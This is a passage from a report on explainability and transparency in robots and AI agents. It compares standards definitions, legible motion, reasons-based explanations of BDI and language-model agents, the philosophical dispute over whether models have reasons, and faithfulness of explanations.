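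The draft defines explainability as the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making processes are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". This makes explainability the subset of transparency in which the recipient is not an expert. A data log that only an investigator can read makes a robot transparent to the investigator without making it explainable.

The draft distinguishes the two by audience, while this report distinguishes them by content, so each definition of explainability covers cases that the other excludes. A screen on a care robot that shows its battery level and which room it is in meets the draft's definition because it gives non-experts access to the robot's internal state, but it doesn't make the robot explainable in the sense used here because it gives no reasons. A log of the robot's reasons that only an investigator can read makes the robot explainable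 to the investigator in the sense used here, but falls outside the draft's definition because the investigator is an expert.

The standard has a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, and a system can reach different levels for different groups. Apart from users, the groups need the following:

- Bystanders and the wider public should be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects.
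- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the designers tested the system. At higher levels this may include source code, the materials to repeat the tests and the origin of any training data.
- Accident investigators need recordings of the events before an accident (level 1), a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and outputs (level 2), the robot's high-level decisions (level 3), its reasons for them (level 4), and tools for visualising the log (level 5).
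- Lawyers and expert witnesses, whom the IEEE Standards Association now describes as expert advisors in administrative actions or litigation, need evidence about the company as well, such as its quality management and whether it assessed the ethical risks.

Much of this has little to do with the reasons for a particular decision. Even on the scale for investigators, a robot can reach level 3 by recording only what it sensed, decided and did.

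The draft described four levels above zero for users but did not define the fifth. Winikoff and colleagues summarise the published levels, which include a fifth. The table applies them to a care robot that looks after a frail man at home.

| Level | 2021 draft, for robots | Published standard | The care robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No transparency | The man receives no information |
| 1 | A user manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Information on how the system works in general, including any relevant data | A booklet says that the robot gives medicine reminders and responds to falls |
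| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | The same information in interactive form | On a tablet, he can put a figure on the floor and watch a simulated robot respond |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | Answers to "why?" about specific cases | It says that it came in because it heard a crash and he didn't answer |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | Answers to hypothetical questions | It says that if he fell and didn't reply, it would call his daughter |
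| 5 | Not defined | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | It explains each visit in the first week, and later only the unusual ones |

Only level 3 clearly requires reasons for something the robot did. Levels 1, 2 and 4 mainly help the man predict it. A robot that truthfully says it would call his daughter has told him what it would do, but not why it would call her before an ambulance. The draft's levels for users also aren't cumulative, so a robot could have the level 4 function without the level 3 one. The scale measures something users need, but a higher level doesn't always mean more explainability in the sense used here.

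Compliance shows even less, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Winfield and colleagues warn that it would be misleading to say only that a system complies. Their example is an imaginary robot teddy bear that comes with a manual and an interactive guide, announces itself as a robot when it wakes up, and has a data log for investigators. They don't describe it as able to answer a child who asks why it did something.

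*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) proposes a different scale, also from 0 to 5, based on how much the system does on its own initiative. At level 1, people can get an explanation while the system is running. At level 2, the system recognises when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted. Level 5 covers all its behaviour, past, future and hypothetical, for every relevant group. A care robot that answers "what if?" questions but waits for someone to ask would be at level 4 on the IEEE scale and probably level 1 on this one.

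The group that drafted the IEEE standard left open whether a bare log is enough or whether people need an explanation that puts it in context. Such an explanation requires the system to interpret events, which may introduce errors. The group also didn't settle whether something is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but can't understand how it behaves as a whole, as with a deep neural network. The group's own definition seems to answer this second question for the delivery customer, because a file of weights isn't in a form meaningful to them.

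### Incompatible uses of the words

ISO defines transparency as the property that "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders". Its examples include performance, limitations, design choices and data sources, and it warns that disclosing some of these can breach security or privacy. Unlike IEEE, it doesn't require the information to be about the causes of any behaviour. Stating in a leaflet that the delivery robots arrive on time in 97 per cent of cases could contribute to transparency under ISO's definition, but not under IEEE's. ISO also defines explainability separately from transparency, not as part of it. A dedicated transparency standard, ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025), classifies the information that different stakeholders may need.

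The European Commission's expert group on AI, whose guidelines Winfield and colleagues cite, divides transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means documenting the data and processes behind a decision. Communication includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. Under this division, the crash recorder belongs under traceability and the teddy bear's announcement under communication. Explainability is part of transparency here, as it is for IEEE, but the other parts provide different kinds of information rather than the same information for experts. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also uses transparency as an umbrella term, but with reproducibility in place of communication.

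*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* also distinguishes machine transparency from assurance transparency. Machine transparency concerns what goes on inside the system, including explanations of its output. Assurance transparency is "roughly, traceability or auditability", and it covers the decisions of the people who made the system. If a fleet of robotaxis repeatedly fails to hand over control properly in certain places, for example, auditors may need to know why the developers included or changed some of the training data, which even complete crash records from the taxis wouldn't show.

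Zachary Lipton's influential *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) uses interpretability as the umbrella term and divides it into transparency and post-hoc explanation. For Lipton, transparency means understanding the model, at any of three levels. A learned model is *simulatable* if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand how the learning procedure behaves, such as whether it is sure to reach a single solution. Post-hoc explanations, such as a sentence, a highlighted picture or a similar past case, give useful information without showing how the model works.

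What Lipton calls transparency is close to what this report calls interpretability. A network with published weights can therefore be transparent to researchers in this report's sense but not in Lipton's. Lipton also points out that a linear model with thousands of heavily processed inputs can be harder to work through than a small neural network, so the type of model doesn't determine how interpretable it is. The warehouse planner fits neither half of Lipton's division well. Nobody can simulate it, so it isn't transparent in his sense, but its report comes from a record of the decision rather than a later analysis of the model.

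Other papers differ more sharply in how they use these terms. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) says that in its field transparency is often synonymous with explainability or interpretability. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) defines transparency as the degree to which people can observe and predict a system's operations, which would make an ordinary lift fairly transparent. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* reviewed 33 papers and found that 29 raised transparency or a related concept but didn't clearly distinguish these concepts. The review calls a model interpretable if it is inherently transparent, and explainable if a secondary model describes how it works after the fact. By these definitions, MYCIN would be interpretable but not explainable, because it printed the rules it was actually using.

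Leue and colleagues try to distinguish four terms, which they adapt from the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. They define understandability as the ability to make a human understand a system's behaviour, comprehensibility as the ability to present information in a human-understandable format, interpretability as the ability to provide meaning in understandable terms, and explainability as the ability to provide information that helps a human understand the system. It is hard to think of a case where one of these definitions would apply and another would not. The delivery robot's message about ice on the footbridge, for example, seems to show all four abilities.

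The disagreement matters most in contracts and regulations. If a clause requires only a "transparent" robot, the supplier could provide a log, a leaflet or a file of weights. A buyer who wants the robot to give reasons for its actions should therefore request that explicitly.

### Predictable and legible motion

A robot can also inform people by the way it moves. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two properties that people tend to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer the goal quickly and confidently from the movement.

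They model both on the assumption that observers expect efficient movement. Let C be the cost of a path, such as its length or the effort it takes. The cheaper the path to a known goal, the more predictable it is:

predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))

For legibility, suppose the robot's hand started at S and has reached Q. The observer assigns each possible goal G a probability:

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−[C(path so far) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)]) × P(G)

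V_G(Q) is the least effort needed to get from Q to G, and P(G) is how likely the observer initially thought G was. The expression in square brackets is the effort the robot will have wasted if G is its goal, even if it finishes as efficiently as it can. The less waste a goal implies, the more likely it is. A path's legibility is the average probability of the true goal during the movement, weighted toward the early moments because early information is more useful.

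Suppose a cup and a bottle stand 40 centimetres in front of the hand, the cup 15 centimetres to the left and the bottle 15 to the right, and the robot is reaching for the bottle. Let every 10 centimetres of path cost one unit. If the hand moves straight to the bottle, then halfway there it is 7.5 centimetres to the right. A path to the cup through that point would be about 9 centimetres longer than the direct one, so the formula gives the bottle a probability of 71 per cent. If the hand first swings out to a point 20 centimetres forward and 20 to the right, the path to the bottle grows from about 43 to 49 centimetres, but a path to the cup through the same point would be about 26 centimetres longer than the direct one. The probability of the bottle therefore rises to 88 per cent. Someone who already knew that the robot was reaching for the bottle would find the swing odd, so the swing makes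 the movement more legible but less predictable. Without the cup, the bottle would be the only possible goal, and the straight path would be both predictable and legible.

Dragan and colleagues report experiments that support the models and confirm that predictability and legibility can conflict. Exaggerating a movement makes it more legible only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a movement could depart from what observers expect. In studies with novice users, legibility increased within that limit, but beyond it people found the movement confusing and were less confident that they knew the robot's intention. The formula alone doesn't predict this because it compares only the goals on its list, while a person watching a very strange movement may conclude that the robot has some other goal or is broken.

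Legible motion can show people a robot's goal, but a robot needs more than that to be explainable. If an observer wants to know why the hand is moving to the right, the goal is the reason, and the curved path shows it before anyone asks. But the path doesn't show why the robot chose the bottle over the cup, or what it believes is in the bottle. An observer may also think the hand swung wide to avoid an obstacle. And a technician could record the curved path once and have an arm replay it every time. The movement would be just as legible, although the arm had made no decision that it could explain.

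In their survey *Explicability? Legibility? Predictability? ...* (2019), Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues found that researchers who plan robots' behaviour use these and related terms in overlapping and sometimes conflicting ways. They call behaviour *explicable* if it matches what the observer expects, which is close to what Dragan and colleagues call predictable. They reserve *predictable* for behaviour whose remaining steps an observer can foresee from the steps so far. For example, a robot that unexpectedly turns into a corridor with only one exit behaves inexplicably, but its next moves are predictable. *Legible* keeps its meaning of behaviour that reveals the robot's goals. They also treat privacy and security as the same problem in reverse, since a robot that can calculate what its movements reveal can use the calculation to hide its goal. The healthcare review, by contrast, uses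 explicability to mean intelligibility combined with accountability.

Some research on human-robot interaction treats explainability and predictability as parts of transparency. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025) starts by dividing transparency into what a robot is doing (legibility), why it is doing it (explainability) and what it will do next (predictability). The researchers wrote 64 statements, such as "The robot's behavior is predictable", covering these three topics and a fourth, whether the observer can form a mental model of the robot. In their first experiment, 322 people each saw one of eight illustrated scenarios about a robot on its way to a charging station, and rated how far they agreed with each statement. After further tests they kept 26 statements, which fell into three groups: illegibility, explainability and predictability.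 The statements about the mental model didn't form a group of their own.

This is some evidence that people without training in robotics can tell "why" apart from "what next". But the three groups were correlated, and the name "illegibility" suggests that one of them consists of negatively worded statements, which can group together because of their wording. The scale also measures only how transparent a robot seems, so a robot that gave a clear but false reason for going to the charging station could still score well on explainability.

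## What counts as the system's reasoning

To tell whether a robot has given a false reason, researchers need to know the true one. With MYCIN this was fairly easy, because its reasons were the rules it had applied. When a neural network chooses a delivery robot's route, it is less clear whether there is any reason to convey or only a very long calculation.

### Rationales and justifications

The draft ISO/IEC specification accepts both rationales and justifications as reasons. A *rationale* is the information, or the analysis of it, on which a system bases its decisions. A rationale for a single decision identifies one or more causes that affected the system's choice. A *justification* is information or analysis sufficient for choosing the decision, whether or not it affected the system's choice.

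For example, a bank's loan program might reject anyone who has missed two or more payments in the past year or whose repayments would exceed 40 per cent of their income. It checks for missed payments first and stops as soon as it finds a ground for rejection. Maria, an applicant, fails both tests. The program rejects her over the missed payments and never calculates the percentage, but the bank tells her by letter that the repayments would be too high for her income. This is true and would have been enough to reject her, so it is a justification, while the missed payments are the rationale. Under the ISO draft, the letter still counts as an explanation.

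If Maria relies on the letter, she may apply for a smaller loan, which the program will also reject because of the missed payments. If she relied on the rationale alone, she might wait until the missed payments were more than a year old and then apply for the same loan, which the program would reject because of her income. She needs both grounds to know what to change.

An auditor who wants to know whether the program works properly needs the rationale. The draft's objectives for explainability include identifying the causes of an incorrect decision and ensuring that a decision "was taken for the right reasons". A justification can't achieve either, because it assumes nothing about what affected the decision. The letter about Maria's income would be just as true if the program had in fact rejected her because of her postcode.

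The draft's definition also doesn't specify whose standards make a justification sufficient. The 40 per cent limit is sufficient by the bank's rules, but Maria may think it's a bad rule. Philosophers distinguish *motivating* reasons, which are what moved someone to act, from *normative* reasons, which count in favour of the act. A rationale resembles a motivating reason, but a justification in the ISO sense doesn't have to be a good normative reason.

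The draft defines a cause broadly, as any circumstance that can lead to a decision, including the system's analysis of some factor. If the program had miscounted Maria's payments, the miscounting would be a cause of her rejection and could appear in the rationale. Most people would agree that it caused the rejection, but they wouldn't call it the program's reason for rejecting her.

### How people explain actions

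According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, people most often explain intentional behaviour by mentioning reasons, which Knobe and Malle describe as the beliefs, desires and valuings (likes, dislikes and preferences) in light of which someone acts. They give the example of a man who ran away because he thought there was a bear in the room. They use it to criticise the older practice of sorting explanations into those about the situation and those about the person's disposition, since the man's thought doesn't fit well into either group. The explanation can be correct even if his belief was false and there was no bear.

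A mere cause produces behaviour without the person acting on it. Pepper makes people sneeze, but they don't consider the pepper and decide to sneeze. Intentional actions can also have such causes. Knobe and Malle distinguish reasons from personality traits and from other factors within the person, such as emotions and bodily states. The man's nervous character may help explain why he ran, but it wasn't something he considered in deciding to run. His belief about the bear was both a cause of his running and his reason for it.

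Maartje de Graaf and Malle argue that this account should also guide the design of machines. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), they reason that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. On their view, a machine should explain its actions by citing its beliefs, desires and valuings.

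There is some evidence that people think of machines in this way. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) asked 54 people to explain what autonomous vehicles did in 14 driving scenarios, and surveyed 356 people on how good, complex and trustworthy they found the explanations. People attributed purposes to the vehicles, which supports the claim about what people expect. But people also say that an old car doesn't want to start, so attributing a purpose to a machine doesn't show that it has one. For an explanation in these terms to be true, something in the machine has to correspond to the belief or desire. Programmers have built such things into some programs.

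### An agent that fetches coffee

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues designed explanations for an agent that gets coffee in an office. It is a BDI agent, so its program contains explicit beliefs and goals. They argued that it makes sense to explain autonomous systems using human concepts, because people perceive these systems as working similarly to humans.

The agent's options form a *goal-plan tree*, with the main goal at the top, the ways of achieving it below, and single actions at the ends of the branches:

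- Get coffee, by choosing one of three options:
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available. The agent gets a staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee. For the card, it chooses between its own and a colleague's.
  - Office coffee, if a colleague named Ann is in her office. The agent goes there, takes a coffee pod and makes the coffee.
  - Shop coffee, if the agent has money. The agent goes to the shop, pays and gets the coffee.

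Michael Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* sets out how an agent that has fetched coffee assembles its answer to the question, "Why did you get your own staff card?" Kitchen coffee is free but poor, office coffee is free and decent, and shop coffee is good but expensive. On the day in question, Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. The agent gets its own card, then gets coffee from the kitchen.

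For desires, the method follows the tree upwards from the action and finds three goals: to get a staff card, to get kitchen coffee and to get coffee. It drops any goal that the agent achieves by choosing one option, because the chosen option is more informative. For example, "I wanted kitchen coffee" implies "I wanted coffee". This leaves only the goal of getting kitchen coffee.

Beliefs come from three places:

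- The method collects the preconditions of the action and of everything the agent did before it. It leaves out those that an earlier step in the plan had to bring about, such as being at the shop after going to the shop. Getting the card was the agent's first action, so there are no earlier ones to consider.
- It collects the conditions attached to the action and to the goals above it. The agent had its own card, and a staff card was available.
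- It looks for conditions that failed and so ruled out another option. Ann was not in her office, which ruled out office coffee.

For valuings, the method looks for options that were open but that the agent didn't take. A colleague's card was available, so the agent must have preferred its own. The agent also had money for the shop, so it must have preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. This makes six factors in all:

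| Kind | Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | To get kitchen coffee | A goal above the action |
| Belief | The agent had its own card | The condition for using that card |
| Belief | A staff card was available | The condition for kitchen coffee |
| Belief | Ann was not in her office | The failed condition for office coffee |
| Valuing | Its own card over a colleague's | The agent could have used a colleague's card |
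| Valuing | Kitchen coffee over shop coffee | The agent could have gone to the shop |

In English, the answer might be: "I wanted kitchen coffee. A staff card was available and I had my own, which I prefer to using a colleague's. Ann wasn't in her office, and I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee." If the question had been why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer would have contained only two factors.

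The method's answer depends on how the agent decides, even if its actions stay the same. Suppose the programmers had told the agent to try the office, the kitchen and the shop in that order and take the first available option. It would still have gone to the kitchen, but the method would no longer report a preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee, because the agent would never have considered the shop. We would expect a rationale to depend on the decision process in this way. A method that used only the agent's movements couldn't distinguish between the two programs.

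The valuings are less reliable than the other factors. In its basic form, the method infers a preference from the choice it is supposed to explain. If the program picked an option at random, the method would report a preference that didn't exist. Programmers can reduce this problem by recording in the tree how each option affects things the agent values, such as cost. The agent can then explain that it prefers kitchen coffee because it is free. This is worth doing because Winikoff and Sidorenko found in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* that the people they surveyed were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings.

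Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* describes a related method for agents written in AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents. The method reconstructs a decision from the structure of the agent's plans and a log of what happened. Both methods rely on programmers writing the beliefs, goals and conditions in a form that people can read.

### A planner and a driving network

Many systems combine parts that work in different ways. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff imagines an investigation into a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. The car has a component for sensing and control, a set of rules for common situations, and a planner for unusual ones. The planner's priorities are, in order, to avoid harming pedestrians, damaging occupied vehicles, and damaging empty vehicles and property.

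The investigator asks why the car didn't stop. The system answers that another car was close behind and that it couldn't perform an alternative manoeuvre. Further questions reveal that the image-processing software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as human because packages partly hid them. Winikoff describes how all three components could contribute to such a decision. The sensing component detects an obstacle but rules out stopping because of the car behind. The rules then prohibit a lane change, and the planner selects slowing down and hitting the obstacle as the least bad option left.

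The planner's reasoning fits Malle's terms fairly well. Its predictions about each manoeuvre work like beliefs, and its ordered principles like valuings. Even if it searched thousands of manoeuvres, its reason for choosing one is the comparison between them, so the investigator doesn't need a list of every calculation. But the investigator may ask about a particular alternative, such as swerving onto the pavement. The software can answer only if it has a record of that option or can run the planner again. If the planner discarded swerving early to save time, a later calculation might show that swerving would have been worse, which would justify the choice but wouldn't be the planner's reason for it.

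Like the man who ran from the bear, the car acted on a false belief. An accurate explanation has to include that belief rather than correct it. If the system told the investigator that the car had hit a pedestrian to protect the people in the car behind, it would be right about what happened but wrong about the reasoning. The planner had weighed a collision between cars against damage to what it took to be an object.

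When the investigator asks why the planner believed this, the answer has to come from the image classifier. The packages caused the classifier's mistake much as pepper causes a sneeze, so the chain of reasons ends in a cause. Winikoff proposes giving each component its own recorder and explainer, with references between them so that a follow-up question reaches the right component. The investigator would use a single interface, but the reasons and causes would come from different components.

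In other cars, a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, and may have no separate classifier, list of priorities or stored plan. If the network slows the car at a crossing where a woman is waiting, engineers can highlight the parts of the image that most influenced the braking, or look for a change to the image that would have made the car keep its speed. Neither method finds a stated belief. If the highlighted area includes both the woman and the white stripes on the road, the network may have responded to either or both.

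This is not a serious obstacle under the ISO draft, because a rationale only has to identify causes that affected the decision, and the stripes could be one such cause. In Malle's terms, however, it isn't clear that the network had any reason.

### Agents that leave a written trace

Agents built on language models seem easier to explain because they write in ordinary language as they work. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a program that uses a language model as its reasoning engine and adds memory, tools and a repeated cycle of action and feedback. The agent can leave a trace that contains the user's request, its notes on what to do next, its commands to tools such as a search engine, and the results. Zhu and colleagues argue that methods developed for static models have limitations when applied to agents, because an agent's decisions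 build on one another over time.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examines the difference between explaining a classifier and explaining an agent. A classifier gives one output for one input, y = f(x), so researchers can ask which features of x influenced y. An agent produces a sequence of states, actions and observations, (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), and people want to know why it took a particular action at a given point. For a simple classifier of job advertisements, the ranking of the most influential words stayed much the same when the researchers altered the data, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The correlation for a small neural network on the same test was 0.61.

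For the agents, the researchers had a language model look for faults in each trace without telling it whether the agent had succeeded. In 50 airline customer-service tasks, it found that the agent had lost track of the state of the task in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. The sample is small and the figures are not entirely consistent, since the percentages imply 31 successful runs and the paper elsewhere reports 28. The researchers also used SHAP, a common method for estimating how much each feature contributes to a model's output, to rank the faults by their influence on a prediction of success or failure. The ranking summarised the runs as a group but couldn't locate the mistake in any one of them.

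Losing track of the task may cause an agent to fail, but it isn't the agent's reason for doing anything. For example, an agent might book a customer onto the wrong flight because it is using an outdated date, while its reason for choosing that flight was that the customer asked for the next one available. A developer mostly wants to know about the outdated date, but the customer may also want to know the agent's reason.

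Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, set out to turn traces into explanations for users. Their method first divides the user's request into separate requirements. If someone asks which of two museums opened first, for example, the agent needs an opening year for each. At every step of the trace, the method then determines three things about each requirement:

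- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled
- whether the agent's own notes or its commands to tools contain evidence for it
- whether the results from tools contain evidence for it

A language model proposes the entries and must point to the part of the trace that supports each one. Ordinary code then discards entries whose pointers are missing or of the wrong kind and assigns one of eight labels. The table applies the labels to the second museum, which opened in 1902.

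| Treated as settled? | Evidence from the agent? | Evidence from tools? | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | A web page gives 1902, the agent notes it and moves on |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded | The agent writes 1902 without looking it up and moves on |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | A web page gives 1902 and the agent moves on without noting it |
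| No | No | No | Genuine gap | The agent has found no year and keeps looking |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | The agent has found no year but moves on |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | The agent has written 1902 but keeps looking |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | A web page gives 1902 but the agent keeps looking |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | A web page gives 1902 and the agent notes it but keeps looking |

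The method counts the last four as mismatches between behaviour and evidence, but a mismatch isn't always a mistake. For example, an agent that writes down 1902 from memory and then sensibly checks it online would get the label "missed internal evidence".

Finally, a language model turns the completed report into a short explanation and may use only what the report contains. For an ungrounded step, the explanation might be that the agent answered without finding out when the second museum opened.

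The researchers tried the method on 548 traces from three kinds of agent that answered questions, mostly using search and other tools. For 32 of the traces, a person filled in the same kind of report. On average, the method's reports reproduced 82 per cent of the entries in the human versions, with any error in an entry making the whole entry wrong. When the researchers asked the same language model to write the whole report in one go, the figure was 6 per cent. The method did worst, at 64 per cent, on traces that mainly contained an agent's own reasoning and no explicit tool calls. There were only eight such traces, but the result suggests that the method works better when there is something else to check the agent's notes against.

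Human raters gave a favourable overall rating to 97 per cent of the explanations that came from the method's reports, but to only 31 per cent of those that the language model wrote directly from the trace. They considered 73 per cent of the direct explanations reasonably complete but 46 per cent unfaithful to the trace, so an explanation can look complete while misreporting what the agent did. A language model judging several hundred pairs also preferred the full method, but it was more lenient than the human raters and identified only 11 of 33 explanations that they considered poor overall.

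All the tasks involved answering questions, and the method can only explain what the trace contains. The people who wrote the reference reports also worked from the traces, so their agreement with the method shows that it describes the traces well, but not that the evidence in a trace led the agent to its answer. The language model may have learned the museum's opening year in training, and might have given the same answer if the web page had been blank. The page would then be a justification for the answer rather than its rationale. The agent's notes can't establish whether it relied on the page either. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that such notes are self-reported and may differ from what drove the behaviour, and recommend checking each stated intention against the action that followed.

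### The dispute over reasons

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that it is a mistake to describe the output of a black-box model in terms of the model's reasons. Philosophers have two main kinds of theory about what it is to explain an action by a reason, and Graff argues that neither fits:

- On causal or dispositional theories, a reason explanation refers to states that lead the person to act. But someone who acts for a reason also takes it to count in favour of the action. Graff finds it unclear how the internal states of a black-box model could provide a basis for this attitude.
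- On interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives it must be able to answer questions about why something matters to the decision-maker, who must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff argues that black-box models and the methods for explaining them don't meet these conditions.

A human loan officer who rejects Maria because of her income can say why income matters, perhaps because the officer doesn't want people to take on debts they can't repay. The officer's manager can then expect the same concern to guide the next decision. If a neural network rejects her, a highlighted "income" field shows that income influenced the output, but it doesn't show any such concern behind the decision. Graff concludes that these methods are better understood as providing causal explanations than reasons, and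 that talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead people to rely on a system too much.

This objection concerns black-box models, so it doesn't apply directly to the coffee agent. The agent's choices depend on entries in its program, so an explanation that cites those entries at least identifies something that affected the decision, whether or not they are really beliefs.

Zerilli, one of the philosophers Graff opposes, argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, or something close to it, is often enough for people to judge whether an automated decision is justified, as long as the explanation tracks how the system behaves. The argument starts from how people explain official decisions. A judge might give a lenient sentence out of a belief that the offender was remorseful and a desire to help with rehabilitation. People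 accept such reasons without an account of the judge's brain, which is no easier to follow than a neural network. Zerilli therefore thinks that explaining a machine's decision doesn't generally require a complete account of its workings, although some purposes require a deeper explanation.

Zerilli relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*. A person could predict a chess computer's moves by studying its circuits or its design, but it is far easier to treat it as a rational player that knows the rules and wants to win, and work out what such a player would do. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour people can usefully and extensively predict in this way is an intentional system. List (2024) takes a similar approach in *Can AI systems have free will?*, which recommends asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent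 rather than looking for some mysterious property inside it.

The driving network could be tested this way. One explanation is that it believes the woman is about to cross and wants to avoid hitting her. Another is that it slows down for white stripes. Both predict that the car will slow in her case, so that case can't decide between them. Engineers could send the car past an empty crossing, and then along a street without a crossing where a dummy moves off the kerb. If the car keeps its speed at the empty crossing and brakes for the dummy, only the explanation about belief has predicted its behaviour.

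Zerilli's standard is stricter than the draft's definition of a justification. The bank's letter to Maria would fail Zerilli's standard, because anyone who relied on the letter would expect the bank to approve a smaller loan. But an explanation can predict decisions correctly and still conceal their real cause. A network that rejects people by postcode may appear to reject them for low income, because people in poorer districts usually earn less. An explanation based on income would predict most of its decisions but fail for well-paid applicants in those districts, who may have the strongest grounds for complaint. Tests therefore need to include cases where the income and postcode explanations predict different decisions.

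*grokking the intentional stance* points out that researchers can require such predictions to hold in situations unlike those they have observed. To meet that requirement well, they would want an account that mirrors the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible. This stricter test brings Zerilli's position closer to Graff's, but Graff would still not accept that the causes amount to reasons.

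Zerilli is mainly concerned with whether people can assess a decision, while Graff is concerned with what kind of explanation they have received. It seems possible to accept much of both views. Engineers can use the language of belief and desire as shorthand for a pattern that has held up in tests, as long as they don't present it as a record of what went on inside the system. Without such tests, giving only the cause is safer. For the driving network, engineers could tell the passenger that the car slowed because its camera picked up the crossing. The passenger might prefer to hear that the car thought someone was about to step out, but might then expect it to notice people who step out elsewhere. Without tests on other streets, nobody knows whether it would.

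## Faithfulness: whether the explanation matches the process

A passenger may find "the car slowed for the white stripes" and "the car slowed for the waiting woman" equally sensible explanations, but the network may have responded to only one of them. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches the process that produced the behaviour. Some authors call this property fidelity, veracity or explanation accuracy. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast faithfulness with *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find an explanation.

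An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, developers might train a second program on human-written explanations so that it can explain the first program's decisions. The second program learns what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing in its training ties its text to those decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reasoned. They think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an unconvincing one would at least make the judge suspicious.

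True explanations can also sound wrong. A weeding robot might learn to recognise thistles by their shadows if its developers took all the training photographs at midday. A farmer who asked why it pulled up a plant would probably find "its shadow was jagged" less convincing than "its leaves were jagged". Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against measuring faithfulness by people's ratings. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. This claim seems too strong for systems that leave a readable record. In a study by Vineis and colleagues, people who rated explanations of agents' traces could say which ones were unfaithful to the trace.

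### Wrong decisions with true explanations

A system can faithfully explain a wrong decision. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes *explanation accuracy*, or faithfulness, from *decision accuracy*, or whether the system's judgement is right. Either can occur without the other. The table shows the four combinations for a weeding robot that decides only by the shape of a plant's leaves.

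| | Faithful: "I pulled it up because of its leaves" | Unfaithful: "I pulled it up because it was outside the row" |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision: the plant was a thistle | The farmer learns what the robot looks for | The farmer wrongly expects it to spare thistles inside the row |
| Wrong decision: the plant was a young carrot | The farmer knows that the robot confuses carrot leaves with thistle leaves | The farmer sows in straighter rows, and the robot keeps pulling up carrots |

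A faithful explanation of a mistake is more useful for repairing the robot than an unfaithful explanation of a success. An unfaithful explanation is hardest to catch when the decision was right, because the farmer has no reason to investigate once the thistle is gone. Even mistakes may go unchecked, since people can find the explanation of a wrong answer persuasive. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) cites studies in which this often happened with language models.

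Comparing the robot's explanation with an expert gardener's is also a poor test of faithfulness, because the gardener gives good reasons for pulling up a thistle and the robot may have acted on bad ones. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that any test that relies on correct answers from people tends to measure what the model *should* have done.

An explanation can be more or less faithful. "Because of its leaves" omits the calculation that turned an image into a decision, and Phillips and colleagues accept that simplification. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation is an approximation that always loses information, so it will depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs. For example, the explanation about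 leaves might be reliable for photographs taken in daylight but not for those taken at dusk.

### Reading the record or building a second model

Winikoff and colleagues describe how engineers can build a separate model of the deciding component and generate explanations from that model, instead of from the component itself or its log. Engineers can then test how well the model agrees with the component.

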